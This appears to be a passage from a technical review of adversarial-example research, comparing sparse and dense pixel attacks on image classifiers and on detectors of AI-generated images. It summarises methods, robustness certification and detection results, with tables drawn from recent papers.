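A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.03 as 0.47, and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The sum of these values is close to the true count when every change is either large or zero, and it falls gradually as any change shrinks.

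The attack divides this count by the number of values in the image, adds a penalty, and minimises the result. While the network classifies the image correctly, the penalty is 1 plus the correct class's lead over the next-highest class. Once the network misclassifies the image, the penalty is zero and the attack only has to reduce the count.

The smooth count shrinks changes but rarely makes them exactly zero, so σ-zero also uses a threshold. After each step, it cancels every change smaller than the threshold, which starts at 0.3. If the altered image fools the network, the threshold rises slightly, and otherwise it falls. The adjustments get smaller as the search goes on, and the attack returns the successful image with the fewest changes. In one example, a picture of a frog had 2,813 changed values early in the search, and the network still classified it correctly. Later, 1,381 changes made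 the network classify it as a chameleon, and by the end of the search 52 changes were enough to do so.

The threshold is the main reason σ-zero changes so few values. With it, the attack changed a median of 32 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values on one network and 20 on another. When Cinà and colleagues removed the threshold, the attack typically changed more than 3,000.

They tested the attack on the whole CIFAR-10 test set and on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Each gradient attack was allowed 1,000 steps. Sparse-RS was allowed 2,000 queries because each gradient step takes two passes through the network. The table shows success rates in per cent, and each row gives the result for the better version of Sparse-PGD.

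| Network | Values changed | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against L-infinity attacks | 24 | 72.5 | 66.4 | 77.1 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 attacks | 24 | 59.2 | 64.8 | 75.1 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L1 attacks | 24 | 49.4 | 55.9 | 55.7 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 100 | 89.3 | 95.4 | 99.7 |
| ImageNet, trained against L-infinity attacks | 100 | 45.9 | 66.3 | 78.8 |

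σ-zero did best in 17 of 18 comparisons. The rates appear to include images that the network got wrong before any change, which makes every attack look somewhat stronger than it was.

These budgets count colour values, not pixels. A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, so 24 changed values could affect anywhere from eight to 24 pixels. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that attacks designed to minimise one of these counts did better on it than attacks designed to minimise the other, so the choice of count affects which attack looks best.

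### Why a gradient can rank pixels wrongly

The saliency map and Sparse-PGD use the gradient to choose which pixels to change. But a gradient describes the effect of a slight change to a pixel, and a few-pixel attack may turn a black pixel white, so the gradient may mispredict the effect. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* includes a lemma that bounds this error.

The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, so the attack succeeds when the margin is negative. If the attacker changes one pixel's colour by v, and the gradient of the margin at that pixel is g, the predicted change in the margin is g·v. By the lemma, the true change differs from this by at most λC/2, where C is the number of colour channels and λ is the fastest rate at which the pixel's gradient can vary as its colour changes.

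If the colour changes gradually, then after a fraction t of the change, the gradient has moved from its starting value by at most λt times the length of v. Over the whole change, the resulting error adds up to at most λ/2 times the squared length of v. Each channel runs from 0 to 1, so the squared length is at most C.

Suppose a grey image, where C is 1, has two pixels with a λ of 0.4. Based on the gradient, completely changing the first pixel would lower the margin by 0.30, and completely changing the second would lower it by 0.20. Each estimate could be off by up to 0.2, so the true reduction is between 0.10 and 0.50 for the first pixel and between 0 and 0.40 for the second. The second pixel could therefore be the better choice.

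For changes of 0.01, the predictions shrink to 0.003 and 0.002, but the possible error shrinks to 0.00002, so the ranking is certain to be right. The same gradient can still be unreliable for predicting the effect of a complete change.

Measurements confirmed that the misranking the lemma shows to be possible does happen. In two ImageNet networks trained against L-infinity attacks, the test used the 0.1 per cent of unused pixels predicted to lower the margin most. Changing one of them should have lowered the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but it raised the margin by 0.02 to 0.05, which strengthened the network's original answer. On nine CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between predicted and true effects was positive but weak, at 0.10 to 0.28.

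These measurements come from partway through a search, on images the attack had not yet succeeded on. The gradient was more useful earlier in the search. On the nine CIFAR-10 networks, before step 100, changes proposed using the gradient were 2.9 to 10.8 times as likely to work as Sparse-RS's random changes, and before step 1,000 they were 2.1 to 4.6 times as likely.

### Testing every swap

The attack built on these findings, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), hedges between the two older approaches. It uses the gradient to suggest changes but keeps a change only if the measured margin falls. It works as follows:

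1. Start with a random set of pixels, as many as the budget allows, in random colours.
2. Use the gradient to predict how much each unused pixel would help and how much each pixel in the set is helping now.
3. Draw some pixels to add, favouring those with good predictions, and an equal number to drop, favouring those that seem to help least.
4. Set each colour channel of the new pixels to 0 or 1, whichever the sign of the gradient favours.
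5. Run the network on the result. Keep the swap if the margin has fallen, and otherwise undo it and don't propose those pixels again until some other swap has worked.

The first swaps replace up to 80 per cent of the set, and later ones replace only one or two pixels. The draw only loosely follows the ranking of new pixels. A new pixel whose predicted effect is two standard deviations above average is only about 1.6 times as likely to join the set as an average one. When the attack drops pixels, the same lead makes a pixel about seven times as likely to be picked, because predictions are often more reliable for pixels already in the set. On four ImageNet networks, the rank correlation between predicted and true effects was 0.63 to 0.65 for those pixels and only 0.06 to 0.12 for new ones.

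The table shows the percentage of test images each network still classified correctly, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Each attack had 10,000 steps and was run on 1,000 or 2,000 images. In the last column, an image counts as fooled if Sparse-RS or either version of Sparse-PGD fooled it. Researchers use this combination as the standard test.

| Network | Pixels changed | Sparse-PGD, better version | Sparse-RS | GRS | Older attacks combined |
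|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 5 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L-infinity attacks | 20 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 attacks | 20 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against Sparse-PGD | 20 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 58.0 | 61.3 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 50 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| ImageNet, trained against L-infinity attacks | 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 26.4 | 28.4 |

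Twenty pixels are 2 per cent of a CIFAR-10 image, and 50 are 0.1 per cent of an ImageNet image. Across 18 such settings, GRS was significantly stronger than the combined attacks in eight, and it was either stronger or within one percentage point of them in 17. It also needed less than half the computation that the combination can take.

σ-zero did much worse here than in its own tests. It left 19 to 37 per cent of images correctly classified on the nine CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 3 to 12 per cent for GRS. But σ-zero tries to change few values, and this test counted pixels. On two of the five ImageNet networks, it did as well as GRS.

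Checking each swap contributed far more to the attack's success than ranking the pixels well. Between 11.5 and 29.2 per cent more of the CIFAR-10 images withstood the attack when GRS accepted every swap without checking it. Only 0.5 to 1.3 per cent more did so when an earlier version of GRS proposed pixels at random but still checked them.

A simplified model explains the difference. Suppose an attacker selects 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels, and needs ten of them to be among the 50 that are helpful. If he changes his selection at random and accepts every change, he can expect to succeed at most about once in 70 million steps. If he swaps one pixel at a time and keeps only the swaps that help, he needs about 300 steps.

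The network trained against Sparse-PGD still classified 80.5 per cent of its images correctly when Sparse-PGD attacked it, but only 61.4 per cent when the attack used random swaps. Like the retrained Android detectors, it looked strongest against the attack it had trained on, so testing it with that attack alone would have overstated its robustness.

Training against dense attacks also gave some protection. When the earlier version of GRS changed five pixels, the network trained against L-infinity attacks still classified 45 per cent of images correctly, compared with 6 per cent for the ordinary network. The networks also differed in their training data, which may explain part of the gap. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) cautions that a network vulnerable to the usual attacks may resist one-pixel attacks, and vice versa.

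### Pixels placed at random

GRS proposes pixels at random but discards the ones that don't help, so its final pixels are still selected. A proper control would choose the positions at random, keep them fixed, and then search for the best colours.

*LP-BFGS attack* (2022) tests how the choice of colour values affects an attack's success. The attack estimates how much each value contributes to the network's answer and optimises only the highest-ranked ones. The paper compares this with optimising random values or the lowest-ranked ones. With 1,000 changed values, or 0.51 per cent of the image, the attack succeeded 97.6 per cent of the time with the top-ranked values, 94.7 per cent with random ones and 69.1 per cent with the lowest-ranked.

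Choosing the positions therefore added only 3 percentage points with this many changes. The advantage shrank as the number of changes grew. The attacker still chose the values, as in Sheatsley and colleagues' tests with five random traffic features, so the result is only weak evidence of how random noise would affect the classifier.

### Proving that a few pixels are not enough

*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents an exact check for few-pixel attacks, much like Zaro's for tree ensembles. The check can prove that no change to a given number of pixels will alter a network's label for a particular image.

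The method replaces the network with a linear function that never exceeds the true margin. Because the function is linear, the worst five-pixel change alters the five pixels that can each lower it most. If the function stays positive after that change, no five-pixel change can make the network misclassify the image.

This estimate is often too pessimistic, so FocusBranch divides the problem into cases. One case might require at least two of the changed pixels to lie in a certain group of four. That case allows fewer combinations, so its estimate is tighter. The program splits any undecided case again. If a case is down to a single set of pixels and still undecided, the program resolves it with mixed-integer programming. FocusBranch has to cover many sets at once because a 28 by 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels.

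Deng and colleagues tested 11 small networks on 100 images each, from MNIST and a similar collection of clothing pictures. They first used the σ-zero attack to find images that a network would misclassify after a few pixels were changed, then tried to certify the rest as robust, with a limit of 30 minutes per image. The table, calculated from their counts, shows the results for the images that the networks originally classified correctly.

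| Pixels changed | Certified safe | Known to fail | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| 4 | 79% | 20% | 1% |
| 5 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| 6 | 35% | 39% | 26% |

For five-pixel changes, FocusBranch certified 641 images, compared with 375 for the best earlier method. Five of the 11 networks had been trained to resist few-pixel changes, so ordinary networks might do worse.

Certification gets much harder with larger networks and colour images. On a CIFAR-10 network with 4,852 neurons, Deng and colleagues tried only three-pixel changes and certified four of nine correctly classified images. On an MNIST network with 34,688 neurons, they certified eight of nine for three-pixel changes, taking about 13 minutes per image on average. Current attacks use budgets of 20 to 100 pixels on far larger networks, well beyond what the method can check. A three-pixel certificate also doesn't guarantee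 robustness to a tiny change in every pixel.

### A few pixels against all of them

Few-pixel attacks can fool many networks while leaving most of the image unchanged. They are seldom evidence that changing a few pixels works better than changing all of them, because the two kinds of attack usually have different limits on the perturbation.

In *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack*, Lin, Lou and colleagues (2025) compare a dense attack with their own sparse attack on a picture of a panda. The dense attack, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps, changed 150,523 of the image's 150,528 values, while the sparse attack changed four. Both made a second network, which neither attack had used, label the panda a mink, with 98.6 per cent confidence for the dense attack and 97.9 per cent for the sparse one.

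The contrast is striking, but it comes from a single image, and counting changed values will always favour the sparse attack. For example, a dense attack might change every value in such an image by 0.01, while a sparse one changes four values by the full range of 1.

| Measure | Dense change | Sparse change |
|---|---|---|
| L0 norm | 150,528 | 4 |
| L1 norm | 1,505 | 4 |
| L2 norm | 3.9 | 2 |
| L-infinity norm | 0.01 | 1 |

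The sparse change is smaller in three norms and a hundred times larger in the fourth. If the dense attack could succeed with changes of 0.001, its L2 norm would fall to 0.39, which is also smaller than that of the sparse change. A fair test would therefore compare the smallest successful sparse change with the smallest successful dense change.

The two approaches also have more in common than their results suggest. Lin and colleagues' attack starts from a dense perturbation and removes most of it, and σ-zero changed thousands of values in the frog image before reducing the number to 52. Both attacks find useful directions for many values before settling on a few.

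## Image attacks forced to spread out

The sparse and dense attacks on the panda picture had different limits, so they couldn't show whether an attack needs concentrated changes to succeed. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested this more directly by keeping an attack's L1 budget fixed and capping the change to any single colour value. The L1 budget limits only the total change, so without the cap an attacker could put most of it into a few values.

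### A budget with a cap

Under the joint constraint, the changes can add up to at most B, no value can change by more than c, and every value must stay between 0 and 1. Setting c to 1 has no effect, because the range already prevents larger changes.

The lower the cap, the more values an attacker has to change to use the whole budget. With a budget B of 4, changing four values could be enough if the cap c is 1, but the attacker has to change at least 64 if c is 16/255, or about 0.063.

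The attacks refine an image step by step. When a step breaks these limits, a projection replaces the proposed changes with the nearest allowed set. It reduces every change by the same amount, stopping at zero, and lowers any that are still too large to the cap. A search finds the smallest reduction that brings the total within the budget.

Suppose an attack proposes changes of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 with a budget of 1. Without a cap, the projection subtracts 0.2 from each, stopping at 0, which leaves 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0. With a cap of 0.4 on each change, it subtracts 0.05 and cuts the first two to the cap, which leaves 0.4, 0.4, 0.15 and 0.05. Both results add up to 1, but the second spreads the total over four values instead of two.

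Shirian and colleagues measure this spread by effective support, the square of the L1 norm divided by the sum of the squared changes. If an attack changes k values by the same amount, its effective support is k. If the changes are uneven, it is less than k. In the example, the cap raises effective support from 1/(0.49 + 0.09), or 1.7, to 2.9. Very small changes hardly affect effective support, but each one adds 1 to the L0 norm.

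### Eighteen settings

The experiment used three existing attacks with 100 steps each. APGD-L1 is a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. SLIDE changes only the values with the steepest slopes at each step. FMN-L1 looks for the smallest change that causes an error.

Shirian and colleagues ran the attacks on two ordinarily trained networks for each of three image collections. They used all 10,000 test images from each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and 1,000 images from ImageNet. The budget was 4 for the CIFAR images and 20 for the larger ImageNet ones.

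They tried caps between 64/255 and 2/255 and chose the tightest that kept at least 95 per cent of the uncapped attack's success. Each table entry gives that cap in units of 1/255, then the success rate in per cent without the cap and with it.

| Images and network | APGD-L1 | SLIDE | FMN-L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16 (96 → 93) | 32 (91 → 89) | 16 (96 → 92) |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 8 (97 → 93) | 32 (89 → 88) | 16 (96 → 95) |
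| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8 (97 → 94) | 32 (93 → 92) | 8 (96 → 92) |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 2 (97 → 98) | 8 (91 → 87) | 2 (92 → 90) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4 (89 → 85) | 8 (86 → 83) | 8 (90 → 89) |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4 (64 → 67) | 8 (71 → 68) | 16 (76 → 74) |

A cap of 32/255, about an eighth of the full range, was loose enough in all 18 settings. At the selected caps, the attacks kept a median of 97 per cent of their success. The largest change fell by a median of 80 per cent, and effective support nearly tripled.

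The 97 per cent figure follows partly from the selection rule, which excluded any cap that kept less than 95 per cent. How tight the caps are is better evidence that the attacks didn't need very large changes. If the rule requires 99 per cent, the median cap rises from 8/255 to 32/255, and the loosest is 64/255.

A capped attack could also look more spread out because it uses less of its budget. To check this, Shirian and colleagues took each successful capped attack and ran an uncapped attack on the same image with the same L1 total. For APGD-L1 on the ImageNet ResNet-50, the median largest change was 0.457 without the cap and 0.016 with it, while effective support was 215 without the cap and 1,770 with it. The difference therefore came from how the attacks distributed their changes.

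### Clipping a finished attack

An attacker could instead run the ordinary attack and then clip every change that exceeds the cap, but this works much worse than applying the cap from the start. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a cap of 16/255, FMN-L1 succeeded on 4 per cent of images when clipped afterwards and 92 per cent when capped from the start. For APGD-L1, the figures were 47 and 92 per cent.

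Clipping removes part of the change without putting it anywhere else. In the four-value example, clipping the uncapped result leaves 0.4 and 0.3, so the attack loses 0.3 of its budget. If a unit of change has about the same effect on every value and the attack needs a total change of 0.9, the clipped version fails, but the version that ran under the cap succeeds.

Clipping probably weakens FMN-L1 more because FMN-L1 searches for the smallest change that works. The resulting image lies just past the decision boundary, so removing almost any part of the change can move it back across. A researcher who tested only clipped attacks could wrongly conclude that the attacks depend on a few large changes.

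### When a cap seems to help

At the selected caps, the capped attack succeeded more often than the uncapped one in two of the 18 settings. Some looser caps also raised the success rate above the uncapped attack's in other settings. Every change allowed under a cap is also allowed without one, so the uncapped search must have missed some successful attacks.

The largest gap was for APGD-L1 against ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. The attack succeeded on 63.5 per cent of images without a cap, 78.75 per cent with a cap of 32/255, and 67.25 per cent with the selected cap of 4/255. The success rate with the selected cap was 106 per cent of the uncapped rate. However, an attacker without a cap could also have reached 78.75 per cent. The rate with the selected cap was only 85 per cent of that, which would not have met the 95 per cent requirement.

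Shirian and colleagues looked at a smaller gap by running APGD-L1 five times on 700 ImageNet images, with ResNet-50 as the target. For each image, they kept the result with the highest loss, a measure of the network's error. Success rose from 88.7 to 92.4 per cent without a cap and from 92.7 to 94.4 per cent with a cap of 64/255. The repeated runs therefore halved the gap between the capped and uncapped attacks, from 4 to 2 percentage points.

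One possible reason is that gradients poorly predict the effects of large changes, as in few-pixel attacks, and the cap rules out such changes. Whatever the reason, a weak uncapped search makes a cap seem to hinder the attack less than it does.

The CIFAR-10 results seem more reliable. On 1,000 images, AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, succeeded 98.5 per cent of the time, and APGD-L1 and FMN-L1 came within 3 percentage points of that. When Shirian and colleagues gave both attacks five times as much computation, the capped versions still succeeded about 96 per cent as often as the uncapped ones.

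### Fitting this to the linear rule

For a linear score, an L1 attacker does best to put the entire perturbation into the feature with the largest weight. Capping the change to each feature should therefore weaken the attack, unless many features have equally large weights. But a success rate measures only whether the label changed, so an attack can have much less effect on the score and still succeed.

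For example, an attacker with an L1 budget of 10 can lower the 100-feature detector's score by 20 and needs a drop of only 5. If no feature can change by more than 0.5, the attacker uses the budget to move the five heavy features and 15 light ones by 0.5 each, which lowers the score by 5.75. This cap removes 71 per cent of the attack's effect, but the attack still works, whereas it fails under the cap of 0.3 in the earlier example.

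Spare budget probably explains part of the image results too. When Shirian and colleagues doubled the L1 budget, the selected cap became tighter in ten of the 18 settings and stayed the same in the other eight.

Images also differ from the linear example in ways that favour spreading. Many pixels may have similar effects, and changing one pixel a lot may do less than its gradient predicts. Each value's limited range also prevents an attacker from putting a budget of 4 into one value. In the matched comparison on CIFAR-10, the uncapped APGD-L1 attack had an effective support of about 37 values, even though it was free to concentrate its changes. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these factors contributes.

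### Spread out, but not uniform

The capped attacks still follow gradients and adjust their changes over many steps, so their success doesn't show whether random noise would also work. Shirian and colleagues didn't test noise with the same L1 total.

The attacks are also far from uniform. The effective support of 1,770 on ImageNet is about 1.2 per cent of an image's 150,528 values. Spreading a budget of 20 evenly over the whole image would change each value by about a thirtieth of one brightness step. Even the tightest cap in the experiment allows changes about 60 times as large. The results show that an attack can succeed without very large changes, but not that it can succeed without choosing which values to change.

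Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, tested that choice with a much larger L1 budget, an average of 4/255 per colour value. Their caps varied by location and averaged 12/255, so using the whole budget meant changing more than a quarter of the values. They ranked locations by importance using the gradient on the original image. Their attack rewarded larger changes at locations of above-average importance and penalised them elsewhere.

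The researchers compared the new attack with three others that had the same budget and caps, on ten networks trained to resist attacks. The other attacks put about 11 per cent of their total change into the most important 10 per cent of locations, which is almost an even spread. The new attack put 19 to 30 per cent there. On every network, its success rate was higher than that of the best of the other three, by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points.

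In further tests, part of the gain came from making the change less even, and another part came from using the network's own importance map. Choosing how to distribute the change therefore helped even when the caps forced it to spread widely. However, Shirian and Vadaei report that APGD-L1 adapted to the caps was still stronger than their attack, so an importance map isn't the only way to find a good distribution.

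### Networks trained on attacked images

The cap's effects were less consistent on networks trained with attacked images. Shirian and colleagues tested four of these networks with APGD-L1 and SLIDE. The table gives the tightest cap at which each attack kept 95 per cent of its uncapped success, again in steps of 1/255.

| Images | Attacks used in training | APGD-L1 | SLIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L1 | 32 | 64 |
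| CIFAR-10 | L1, L2 and L-infinity | 64 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | No cap tested | 64 |
| ImageNet | L-infinity | No cap tested | 4 |

For the two networks trained against L-infinity attacks, every cap reduced APGD-L1's success by more than 5 per cent. Such training makes a network more resistant to small changes to many pixels, so an attacker may depend more on large changes to a few.

SLIDE's result on ImageNet goes in the opposite direction, but it rests on only 44 images, the 6 per cent of 731 on which the uncapped attack succeeded. Losing three of them would have been enough to miss the 95 per cent requirement.

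Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, found that adversarial training made attacks less sparse. They trained nine networks on four image collections, with and without attacked images, and used norms from L1 to L2 in both training and testing. For each norm, they set the attack's budget to cut accuracy to a third of its original level. With norms close to L1, attacks on the adversarially trained networks had to change almost the whole image.

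They conclude that this training protects particularly well against sparse attacks. The larger budgets may explain some of the spread, though. An attacker needs a larger L1 total to fool a network that is harder to fool, and once the most useful pixels reach the end of their range, he has to change others.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because an attack could need both a few large changes and many small ones. Duhme and colleagues let the budget grow until the attack worked and counted the changed pixels, while Shirian and colleagues kept the budget fixed and restricted large changes. Duhme and colleagues also included attacks with norms close to L1 in training, while the networks most sensitive to the cap had trained only against L-infinity attacks.

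The number of changed pixels also depended on the algorithm. Duhme and colleagues found that, for most networks, APGD-L1 changed more pixels than Auto-Frank-Wolfe, another gradient method, did with a norm just above L1. So even when one attack changes many pixels, a sparser one might still succeed.

### Whether concentrated changes are easier to notice

An attacker may want to spread changes across an image to make them harder to see. Shirian and colleagues tested the effect of spreading on ImageNet with LPIPS and DISTS, two learned measures of how different a pair of images looks. With the selected caps, the median LPIPS distance from the original image fell by 68 per cent for APGD-L1, 38 per cent for FMN-L1 and 26 per cent for SLIDE. DISTS fell by 62, 33 and 18 per cent respectively. They didn't ask people to look for the changes, so the results suggest only that the spread-out versions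 may be less visible.

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for attacked images that compares a batch of incoming images with a set of clean ones, using the features that the classifier extracts from each image. One part of the test measures how widely the features vary across the batch. The other adds slight random noise to each image and measures how much its features change. The test raises an alarm if the combined difference is larger than expected for clean images, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

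Zhou and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with batches of 50 attacked images. Changing only a few pixels didn't hide the attacks. The detector caught nearly every batch from Sparse-PGD, which changed between 10 and 100 pixels per image, and from APGD-L1 with budgets of 10, 20 and 30.

In a rough comparison based on their results, the concentrated APGD-L1 attack was easier to detect than dense attacks with a similar L1 total. A dense attack limited to 1/255 per value can make changes that add up to about 12, close to APGD-L1's smallest budget. The part of the test that measures feature variation detected 98 per cent of the APGD-L1 batches, but only 21 to 79 per cent of the batches from five dense attacks.

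That doesn't prove that concentration made the attack detectable. The L1 attack may also have moved the classifier's features further, and its L2 norm was probably larger. The other part of the test, which adds noise, detected only 23 per cent of the same APGD-L1 batches, so detection depends on what a detector measures. With a limit of 3/255 or more, the full test caught nearly all the batches from four of the five dense attacks and at least 86 per cent from the fifth.

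An attacker can also mix altered images with clean ones instead of sending 50 altered images together. When Zhou and colleagues did this with a dense attack, altering one image in five, the detection rate fell from 100 to 35 per cent. The program had limited success when 2 per cent of the images were altered, or one in a batch of 50. They ran these mixed-batch tests only with dense attacks.

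## Synthetic-image detectors: where changing every pixel works

A synthetic-image detector judges whether a picture came from a camera or from a generative model. Much of the evidence it uses can be faint and spread over the whole picture, so changing every pixel slightly can make the detector much less accurate. In tests published in 2026, one such attack cut the average detection rate of four detectors from 90 to 3 per cent.

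### One brightness step or 1 per cent of the picture

In 2020, Carlini and Farid attacked a detector that had trained on pictures from a single generator but worked on almost all the generators of the time. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.95. With full access to the detector, they tried two very different changes:

- Flipping the lowest bit of each pixel, which moves its value by one step on a scale from 0 to 255, lowered the area to 0.0005.
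- Changing 1 per cent of the image area lowered it to 0.08.

An area under the ROC curve of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Both attacks pushed the area below that, so the detector usually rated fakes as less likely to be synthetic than real pictures. After the first attack, a fake scored higher than a real picture in only about one of every 2,000 comparisons.

The dense attack did more damage, but the two attacks had different perturbation budgets. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, and 1 per cent of its area has about 1,966. The dense attack moves every value by one step, while the small-area attack can move its few values by as much as their range allows. The two changes have the same L1 norm if each value in the small area moves by 100 steps, and the same L2 norm if each moves by ten. The largest single change in the small-area attack is probably far bigger than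 in the dense one. The results show that either attack could defeat this detector, but not which one works better with the same budget.

Full access wasn't necessary either. An attack that knew nothing about the detector still lowered the area to 0.22.

### Four detectors under a capped attack

Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026), in *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, tested four detectors that use different kinds of evidence:

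- GramNet uses statistics of texture across the whole image.
- RINE uses CLIP, a general-purpose image model. According to Koutlis and Papadopoulos (2024), in *Leveraging Representations from Intermediate Encoder-blocks for Synthetic Image Detection*, CLIP's last layer mostly captures what a picture shows, so they designed RINE to use the earlier layers too, which keep more fine detail.
- D³ compares CLIP's features for a picture with those for a copy that has its patches shuffled.
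- SPAI learns the frequency spectrum of real photographs, meaning how their content divides between coarse shapes and fine detail, and checks whether a picture fits it.

The fake pictures came from five generators: BigGAN, an older type of network; two versions of Stable Diffusion; VQDM, another diffusion model; and VAR, which builds a picture from coarse to fine. Each generator supplied 2,000 test images.

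The simplest attack was projected gradient descent with full access to the detector. It could change every value by up to 16 steps out of 255. This L-infinity limit favours dense attacks. The attack cut the average detection rate from 90.4 to 2.9 per cent. GramNet, D³ and SPAI detected no fakes from any generator. The overall average implies that RINE still caught about 12 per cent, though its rate varied widely between generators.

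RINE's partial resistance is probably due more to the weakness of the attack than to the strength of RINE. Awad and colleagues also tried MIG, a gradient attack with the same cap that borrows from a method for explaining a network's decisions. When they applied MIG to the fakes and then doubled the size of the pictures, RINE detected 0.00 per cent of them. Without the attack, it detected 94 per cent of the enlarged fakes.

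The cap was also larger than needed to defeat some detectors. MIG changed the pictures by only about two steps (root mean square) against GramNet, but by about ten against D³ and RINE. In the worst examples for D³, the attack visibly damaged the texture of fur and other surfaces.

The researchers' own attack, Tricker, is a neural network that alters fake pictures. Training rewards pictures that the detector labels as real and penalises differences from the original, but does not cap the change to any single pixel. Training takes less than two and a half hours on average. Tricker then takes about 13 milliseconds per picture, while MIG takes up to 16 seconds because it starts from scratch each time.

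The average detection rate was 0.71 per cent after Tricker, 1.56 per cent after MIG and 0.35 per cent after MuMoDIG, a refinement of MIG. Tricker changed the pictures by about six steps on average. Weighting similarity more heavily during training made Tricker's changes less effective, and in one test its success rate levelled off at about 82 per cent instead of 99.

### Compression, blur and random noise

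Awad and colleagues didn't test random noise, but they did apply ordinary processing to unattacked fakes. The table shows the detection rates in per cent. The RINE value under projected gradient descent (PGD) is calculated from the overall average.

| Detector | Unaltered | PGD | JPEG, quality 75 | Blur | Half size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GramNet | 93.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 98.7 | 83.0 |
| RINE | 96.0 | 12 | 72.9 | 78.9 | 81.8 |
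| D³ | 87.6 | 0 | 63.2 | 74.1 | 77.2 |
| SPAI | 84.3 | 0 | 83.8 | 92.7 | 82.3 |
| Average | 90.4 | 2.9 | 55.1 | 86.1 | 81.1 |

JPEG compression alone defeated GramNet almost completely. Anyone who attacked GramNet and then saved the pictures as JPEGs could easily mistake the effect of compression for the effect of the attack. Compression hardly affected SPAI, and blurring raised its detection rate. However, the table covers only fakes, so a detector that labeled every blurred picture as fake would also appear to improve.

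*Generalized Synthetic Image Detection with Enhanced RGB-Noise Representation Learning* (2026) also found large differences between detectors under blur and JPEG compression. Its own detector stayed competitive but lost accuracy on blurred pictures, while several others fluctuated severely.

Blurring and compression are poor substitutes for random noise. They remove fine detail systematically, so they can happen to remove exactly what a detector uses. It is also unclear how far they moved the pixel values, which makes it hard to match them to a cap of 16 steps.

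The available tests suggest that random noise does much less damage. Koutlis and Papadopoulos report that it lowered RINE's average score from 98.8 to 95.7. The scores appear to be average precision, which depends on how well a detector ranks fakes above real pictures. Average precision can stay high even when many fakes score below a fixed threshold, so the drop isn't directly comparable with the detection rates above.

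*Detecting Generated Images by Real Images Only* (2023) tested random noise closer in size to the attacks. Its detector was trained on 800 real pictures and no fakes, and it stayed accurate under noise with a standard deviation of up to ten steps. MIG's changes to pictures aimed at D³ and RINE were about as large. But this was a different detector, and the test used only 100 real and 100 generated pictures.

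A dense change can be larger than one that fools a detector and still have no effect if it points in the wrong direction for that detector. When Awad and colleagues trained Tricker against RINE, it fooled RINE with changes of less than four steps. The versions trained against GramNet typically made changes of about six steps, yet RINE still caught 96.4 per cent of the resulting fakes, about the same as without any attack. These fakes came from generators that Tricker hadn't trained on.

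Attacks carried over better between some pairs of detectors than others. MIG attacks on D³ also worked well on RINE, and vice versa, probably because both detectors are built on the same version of CLIP.

### How a faint pattern adds up

Suppose a generator leaves a trace that shifts each of a picture's 196,608 values by a tenth of a step, up in some places and down in others. The shifts are too small to see, but a detector built to match the pattern can add the values that were shifted up and subtract those that were shifted down. The trace then contributes about 19,661 to the score.

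An attacker who also knows the pattern can shift every value by one step against it. This lowers the score by 196,608, ten times the trace's contribution, so the detector rates the picture as more real than a real photograph. If the attacker instead picks the direction of each shift at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by √196,608, or about 443, which is 2 per cent of the trace's contribution.

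A concentrated attack would also defeat this detector. Moving 1,966 values by ten steps each against the pattern would cancel the trace, and most pixels can move that far without leaving their allowed range. The total change would be about 19,660 steps, the same as shifting every value by a tenth of a step. As in the 100-feature example with equal weights, an attacker with a limit on total (L1) change does equally well with either attack. This may partly explain why both of Carlini and Farid's attacks worked, although a real detector is more complicated than a sum.

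Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, 2026) found direct evidence of such a trace. They studied inpainting, in which a generative model replaces part of a real photograph. Many of these models use a network called an autoencoder to compress and rebuild the whole picture, which slightly changes even the parts that were not meant to be edited.

The autoencoder has too little room to store the random noise that a camera's sensor adds to each pixel. If the variance of the fine detail in a photograph is 4, with 1 from the scene and 3 from the sensor, a copy without the sensor noise has a variance of 1. A detector can measure this difference reliably across thousands of pixels, but not from any single one.

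To test whether detectors rely on this trace, Nebioglu and colleagues restored the original pixels everywhere outside the edited area and left the generated part unchanged. The table shows the detectors' accuracy in per cent on equal numbers of real and edited pictures, where guessing would score 50.

| Detector | Ordinary inpainting | Original pixels restored |
|---|---|---|
| Corvi2023 | 94.2 | 55.4 |
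| DDA | 97.6 | 58.4 |
| B-Free | 97.4 | 81.1 |
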